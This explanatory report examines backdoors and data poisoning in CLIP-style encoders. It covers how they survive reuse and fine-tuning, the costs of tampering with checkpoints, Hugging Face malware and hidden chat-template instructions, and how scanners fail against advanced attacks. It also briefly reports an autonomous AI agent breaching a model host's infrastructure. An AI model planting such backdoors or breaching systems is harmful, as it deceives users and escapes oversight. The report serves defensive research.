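A flaw in CLIP's image encoder could affect both the choice of a generator's training images and the evaluation of its output, because both can rely on the Aesthetics Predictor, a small network that takes CLIP's image embeddings as input. The predictor selected the roughly 1.2 billion images of LAION-Aesthetics, and researchers also use it to grade the pictures that generators produce, as Taylor and colleagues point out. One group used its scores to measure how much poisoning had damaged an image generator.

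Many newer chatbots that accept pictures use SigLIP or SigLIP 2 instead of CLIP. Google trained SigLIP 2 on WebLI, a collection of about ten billion web images that it first described in 2022. Some newer image generators have also replaced CLIP's text encoder with a language model. These changes make developers less dependent on the 400 million image-text pairs OpenAI used to train CLIP. But SigLIP 2 also learned from alt text on the open web, and outsiders can't inspect its training data.

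### Why a flaw outlasts its dataset

LAION withdrew LAION-5B and later cleaned it, but this did not change the models people had already trained. Stable Diffusion 2, for example, still has the same text encoder file as before LAION removed the links.

Developers rarely replace an encoder that works, because training a good one is expensive and everything attached to the old one depends on its embeddings. A company that changes the encoder in its image search has to compute new embeddings for every picture in its collection. A chatbot's developer has to retrain at least the part that passes visual information to the language model. Many developers therefore freeze the encoder, leaving its weights unchanged while they train the rest of the system.

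Publishers also can't recall a poisoned checkpoint once people have downloaded it. They usually have no list of its users, some of whom will have downloaded it from a third party or under a different name. Hugging Face can take down a page, but it can't delete the copies on other people's servers.

### Which backdoors survive reuse?

A backdoor that persists in a checkpoint doesn't necessarily affect every system built on it. In *Beyond Native Success*, Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026) reproduced five published backdoors in a small CLIP model, froze each poisoned model, and tested it on several tasks. Most of the tests used CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes.

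Three of the backdoors, including Carlini and Terzis's, succeeded close to 100% of the time, both when the model classified pictures with the trigger and when it supplied image embeddings to a new classifier. The researchers then swapped encoders between poisoned and clean models. A poisoned image encoder with a clean text encoder still gave the attacker's answer more than 99.9% of the time, while the reverse pairing gave it about 10% of the time, which is chance with ten classes. So these backdoors are entirely in the image encoder, and only systems that use that encoder inherit them.

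In image-text retrieval, where the model searches for the best match, the same three backdoors succeeded only 0.01% of the time. This offers limited reassurance because the audit tested searches that start from a text query and rank a fixed collection, and an image backdoor can do little if no picture contains its trigger. When the *BadCLIP++* study put the trigger in the query, one of the same backdoors reached the top search result 59% of the time, even after an attempted repair.

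The other two backdoors were harder to reuse. One worked every time when an image trigger and a specially trained prompt were both present, but only at chance level when either was missing. The other, Yao and colleagues' attack through captions, had almost no effect on any later use. However, the audit's reproduction of that attack was weak. Its best version put the attacker's target among the top five results 21.5% of the time on the attack's own test, whereas Yao and colleagues reported the target as the top result 99% of the time for one of their text triggers. The audit may therefore understate what poisoned captions can do.

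Xiang and colleagues also built a new backdoor by altering the text encoder directly. Adding a nonsense word to a query about cars made the model treat the query as one about aeroplanes, with 99% success. In one test, an untampered image generator produced several pictures and CLIP was used to choose the one that best fitted the prompt. The new backdoor made CLIP choose the attacker's target 75 percentage points more often, while the five older backdoors had little effect or made it choose the target less often. This attack requires access to the weights, so an outsider who only posts pictures and captions couldn't carry it out in this form.

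### A disagreement about classifiers

The audit's most worrying result is that image backdoors survive almost perfectly when someone trains a new classifier on the encoder's embeddings. The *BadCLIP++* study tested two of the same backdoors in this way and got very different numbers:

| Backdoor | Audit, CIFAR-10 | *BadCLIP++* study, CIFAR-10 | *BadCLIP++* study, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | Nearly 100% | 4% | 1% |
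| BadCLIP | Nearly 100% | 8% | 76% |
| BadCLIP++ | Not tested | 48% | 87% |

A simple patch succeeded 97% of the time in zero-shot classification, but only 0.2% of the time on ImageNet after the researchers trained a new classifier. Carlini and Terzis had encountered the same problem in 2021.

The likeliest explanation is that the audit was kinder to the attacker. It seems to have planted and tested the backdoors on the same ten classes, whereas the other study planted them with ordinary captioned pictures from Conceptual Captions and then moved to other datasets. A real attacker doesn't know which classes a stranger will choose later, so the lower numbers are probably closer to what would happen in practice. The 87% shows that a well-designed backdoor can overcome this. (The encoders also differed, and that could explain some of the gap.)

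### Does fine-tuning remove it?

Fine-tuning an inherited encoder on clean data might erase the backdoor. *BadCLIP++* started from OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP and trained it further on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. It then tried to remove the backdoor with ordinary fine-tuning and with three methods designed for the purpose, including CleanCLIP. The table gives attack success rates.

| Backdoor | No repair | Ordinary fine-tuning | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP | TSC |
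|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple patch | 97% | 65% | 17% | 39% | 94% |
| Faint overlay | 99.6% | 58% | 18% | 14% | 97% |
| BadEncoder | 89% | 53% | 15% | 33% | 84% |
| BadCLIP | 99% | 93% | 90% | 2% | 97% |
| BadCLIP++ | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.98% | 96% | 99.99% |

The column for ordinary fine-tuning is the most relevant, because developers fine-tune models anyway. Fine-tuning left the simple backdoors working more than half the time and barely affected the advanced ones. The repairs also lowered a clean model's ImageNet accuracy by three to four percentage points.

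The BadCLIP++ backdoor persists partly because the attack alters the training procedure. Roughly speaking, this steers the model towards weights that can change slightly later without disturbing the backdoor. An attacker who only places pictures on the web can't alter training. But BadCLIP++ also tests other models trained on the poisoned pairs without those alterations, and the backdoor still worked 99% of the time in a classifier built on a vision transformer.

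The amount of poisoned data needed is a bigger obstacle for an outsider. The attack poisoned 0.3% of the pairs, which would be about 1.2 million images in LAION-400M. That is six times as many as an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in 2022. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, 1,500 might be enough and would be easy to get, but nobody has tested this attack on a dataset as large as LAION-400M.

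### Following one backdoor into other systems

Suppose a popular image encoder contains the fireworks seller's backdoor, so it represents any photo with an orange sticker in the corner as a children's toy. A developer uses this encoder to filter a billion new image-caption pairs, keeping the best 30%. The billion pairs include 2,000 photos of fireworks placed there by the seller, each with the sticker and the caption "children's toy".

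If 2,000 stickered photos were falsely captioned as toys, a clean filter might keep 200 of them, because the captions don't match the images. A backdoored filter would give nearly all of them a high score. The new model would then train on about ten times as many poisoned examples, and if its developer published it, others could use it to filter the next dataset. The audit didn't test a dataset filter, but comparing a stickered photo with the word "toy" is close to the classification task on which three of the backdoors worked almost every time.

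A backdoored filter can't create poison, though, so the seller has to get the backdoor into the encoder and then get more pictures into the next crawl. If the backdoor is left over from somebody else's forgotten attack, nobody will be posting pictures with the right trigger, and the filter will work normally. Rewriting the captions would usually stop the attack too, except when the captioning model is built on the same encoder, because it might then caption the stickered fireworks "toy" by itself.

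In a chatbot such as LLaVA-1.5, the developers freeze CLIP's image encoder and train a small network to translate its output for the language model. The language model receives no other information from the image, so if the encoder's output wrongly represents a photo as showing a toy, the model will probably tell the user that it shows a toy.

A backdoor in CLIP might not carry over to a chatbot such as LLaVA. LLaVA uses several hundred outputs from CLIP's second-to-last layer, one for each small patch of the picture, rather than the single embedding for the whole picture. Most published backdoors target that single embedding, so the outputs for patches far from the sticker might still represent fireworks. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy say that these backdoors can spread to chatbots built on a frozen CLIP, but their experiments are on classifiers. The audit didn't include a chatbot either. In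 chatbots whose developers train the image encoder further, such as Qwen3-VL, the backdoor would also have to survive that training.

### Poisoned by accident or on purpose

A popular checkpoint could contain a backdoor because its makers unknowingly trained on poisoned web data, or because someone deliberately altered the weights. The two cases are about equally bad for the user but very different for the attacker.

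An attacker who poisons the web data used to train a checkpoint faces all the difficulties of web-scale poisoning, and also needs the resulting model to become popular. But reuse makes a successful attack more valuable. The groups known to use public image lists are mostly universities and open research projects, which have few users of their own but publish many of the open checkpoints. Stable Diffusion 2 got its text encoder from such a project.

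The illustrative saboteur who bought lapsed domains in LAION-400M could expect to affect 0.36 systems, assuming that each of 12 trained models went into one system and had a 3% chance of passing on the backdoor. Now suppose that one model in 50 becomes popular and ends up in another 100 systems:

extra systems affected = 12 × (1/50) × 100 × 0.03 = 0.72

Reuse therefore triples the expected damage, to 1.08 systems, but the increase comes entirely from the rare event that a popular checkpoint learns the backdoor. The 3% combines a 15% chance that a model learns the backdoor with a 20% chance that the backdoor lasts into a finished system. Only the first of these matters for whether a checkpoint learns it, so the chance of that happening to a popular checkpoint in a given year is 12 × (1/50) × 0.15, or only about 4%. Those odds would suit a saboteur who is happy to gamble, but they do little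 for someone who needs to fool one marketplace.

Someone who tampers with a checkpoint avoids nearly all of this. They start from a good public model, choose the pictures and captions, control the training, and can test the backdoor before releasing anything. According to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026), the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear needed an hour and less than $100 to poison an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. CLIP models are much smaller than most chatbots, so tampering with one shouldn't cost more.

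The hard part of tampering with a CLIP checkpoint is getting people to use the altered copy. Most developers who want OpenAI's CLIP download it from OpenAI's own page and have no reason to prefer a stranger's copy. A tamperer would have to offer something extra, such as a version adapted to medical scans or another language, or imitate a trusted publisher. A company or state that plants a backdoor in its own encoder doesn't have this problem, because users already trust it as the publisher. It would risk its reputation, but the chance of discovery looks low, as with other backdoors.

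An attacker could also break into the site that hosts the model files. Hugging Face disclosed in July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had breached its production infrastructure, as Underhill (2026) reports in *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. A breach doesn't mean that anyone altered a model, but an attacker with enough access could replace a trusted file instead of tricking users into downloading an imitation.

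### Malware on Hugging Face

Attackers imitate trusted publishers on Hugging Face, though the known cases involve malware. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (HiddenLayer, 2026) describes a fake copy of an OpenAI tool that the security company found on 7 May 2026. Its description was nearly identical to OpenAI's but told users to run a script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

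In under 18 hours the page became the site's top trending repository, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer believes the attackers almost certainly inflated these numbers. Of the 667 accounts that liked the page, 657 had names that looked automatically generated and followed one of two patterns. So the real number of victims is unknown, and popularity on the site is poor evidence that a file is safe.

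The harm here came from a malicious script, which would have worked just as well if the repository had contained no model. A poisoned model, by contrast, contains no malicious code. Its weights are ordinary numbers that produce a wrong answer when the trigger appears, so an antivirus scan won't detect the poisoning. Using a file format that can't run code is a sensible protection against malware, but it doesn't help against poisoned weights.

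In a more recent case, attackers got closer to the model itself but did not alter the weights. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on the site in November. It found five malicious language models from two attackers, downloaded 2,428 times in total. The attackers had altered the chat template, a short program that formats each conversation before the model reads it, to add instructions the user couldn't see. In the larger campaign, they had also hidden malware in unused space at the end of the model file. Because these changes were outside the weights, Düzgün's tool can remove them without affecting the weights, and the scan does not measure how many of the 3.27 million repositories contain backdoored weights.

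These cases still tell us something about motive. The attackers were willing to create fake pages, and in one case probably fake popularity, to steal passwords or take control of computers. This kind of attack makes money immediately and works on anyone who runs the file. A backdoored image encoder would make money only if the victim built a product on it and the attacker later found a use for that product. Criminals who can get strangers to download their files will therefore usually profit more from ordinary malware than from a backdoored encoder.

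### What a scan can find

Someone who suspects a checkpoint can examine it without seeing its training data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assimilation Matters*, describe a scanner for text encoders. It relies on an oddity of backdoored ones: when the trigger is present, it dominates the encoder's attention so completely that the internal representations of all the words in the sentence become nearly alike. The scanner works backwards from this symptom:

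1. It inserts an artificial word, represented by a list of numbers v, into each of 4,000 ordinary prompts.
2. It adjusts v to make the symptom as strong as possible.
3. It reports a backdoor if the final v has the expected effect on almost every prompt, and if the score in step 2 gets worse in most directions when v changes slightly.

In step 2, the scanner minimises

L(v) = −(similarity between the words of each prompt) + λ × (similarity to the encoder's normal output) + γ × (similarity to a trusted encoder's output)

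where λ and γ set the weight of the last two terms. The third step is there because clean encoders can show the same symptom, but usually with a more irregular pattern around v.

Wang and colleagues tested the scanner on 1,800 backdoored models and 1,800 clean ones. It caught about 91% of the backdoored CLIP models but also flagged about 13% of the clean ones, a rate calculated from the published precision figures. On SigLIP models it raised no false alarms but missed about a fifth of the backdoors. It still caught backdoors when the attacker knew the method and tried to suppress the symptom it looks for.

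A scan takes under six minutes on average on one consumer graphics card, so a site like Hugging Face could check every CLIP-type text encoder it hosts. False alarms would be a bigger problem. If 10 in 10,000 uploaded CLIP models had a backdoor, the scanner would catch nine of them but also flag about 1,300 clean models, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. That is too many alarms to investigate by hand, although a developer choosing between two similar checkpoints could reasonably avoid the one that was flagged.

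The scanner also looks only for a trigger that sends every sentence to the same target, and the researchers planted their backdoors by altering the training procedure, as someone tampering with a model would. It is unknown whether the scanner would detect a weaker backdoor picked up from web data. It doesn't examine image encoders, which contained the reusable backdoors in the audit.

Scanners for image encoders exist, but they do badly against the newest attack. The *BadCLIP++* study tried three:

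| Model | DECREE | MM-BD | SEER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% flagged | 10% | 10% |
| Simple patch | 80% | 50% | 60% |
| Faint overlay | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| BadCLIP++ | 10% | 30% | 20% |

All these rates are multiples of ten, which suggests about ten models of each kind, so the difference between 10% and 20% may be a single model. The large differences are more trustworthy. Two of the scanners usually detected a simple patch, but none reliably detected BadCLIP++.

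### Checking each picture instead

A developer who can't tell whether an encoder has a backdoor can try to stop triggers from reaching it. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's method covers one part of a picture at a time and measures how much the embedding changes. A small sticker that changes the embedding far more than its size would suggest is probably a trigger, so the software paints over it with plausible background. The method needs only the encoder's outputs, so it also works on an encoder a company rents through an online service.

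The software reduced the average success rate of four older types of backdoor from about 98% to between 3% and 4%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 90% to 84% on one of the two datasets. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy don't give a false-alarm rate, but that drop suggests that the software also paints over things that matter in ordinary pictures.

It took about one second for each of the larger images. A marketplace that checks a few thousand photos a day could easily run it at that speed. A dataset the size of Re-LAION-5B would take about 1.5 million GPU-hours, so it is no use to someone who runs a suspect encoder as a web-scale filter.

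### The case for trusting the old ones

The most widely used open CLIP checkpoints have been public for years, and thousands of researchers have studied them closely without reporting a planted backdoor. This is a good reason to worry less about them, though their age matters more than the scrutiny.

OpenAI released its first CLIP models in January 2021, months before Carlini and Terzis showed how to poison this type of model. To poison those models, an attacker would have had to invent the method privately and apply it to a dataset that nobody outside OpenAI knew about. LAION's early lists and Google's WebLI also predate the publication of split-view poisoning in 2023. Nothing posted on the web today can change a finished checkpoint. A developer can use a published hash to confirm that a copy is identical to the original release, which rules out later tampering but not a flaw in the original.

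The attention CLIP has received is weaker evidence, because most research on it does not look for backdoors. Several of the studies that do concern backdoors assume the official model has none. Wang and colleagues' scanner uses OpenAI's CLIP, or an earlier version of the model under test, as its trusted encoder, so it can hardly show that OpenAI's CLIP is free of backdoors.

Wang and colleagues found an artificial word that makes OpenAI's text encoder ignore the rest of the prompt. An image generator given that word draws almost the same picture whatever else the user asks for. They attribute this to a weakness that nobody planted, and Huang and colleagues' birthday-cake pattern in a public OpenCLIP model may be another example. These findings make it harder to declare an encoder free of backdoors, because a scanner has to distinguish a planted backdoor from the natural weaknesses that even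 a clean encoder has.

No one seems to have systematically scanned the most popular public image encoders. A scan would take little compute compared with training even one of them. It would be most useful for the checkpoints that the argument from age doesn't cover: encoders that small groups trained on recently downloaded lists, and the many modified versions that individuals have uploaded since.
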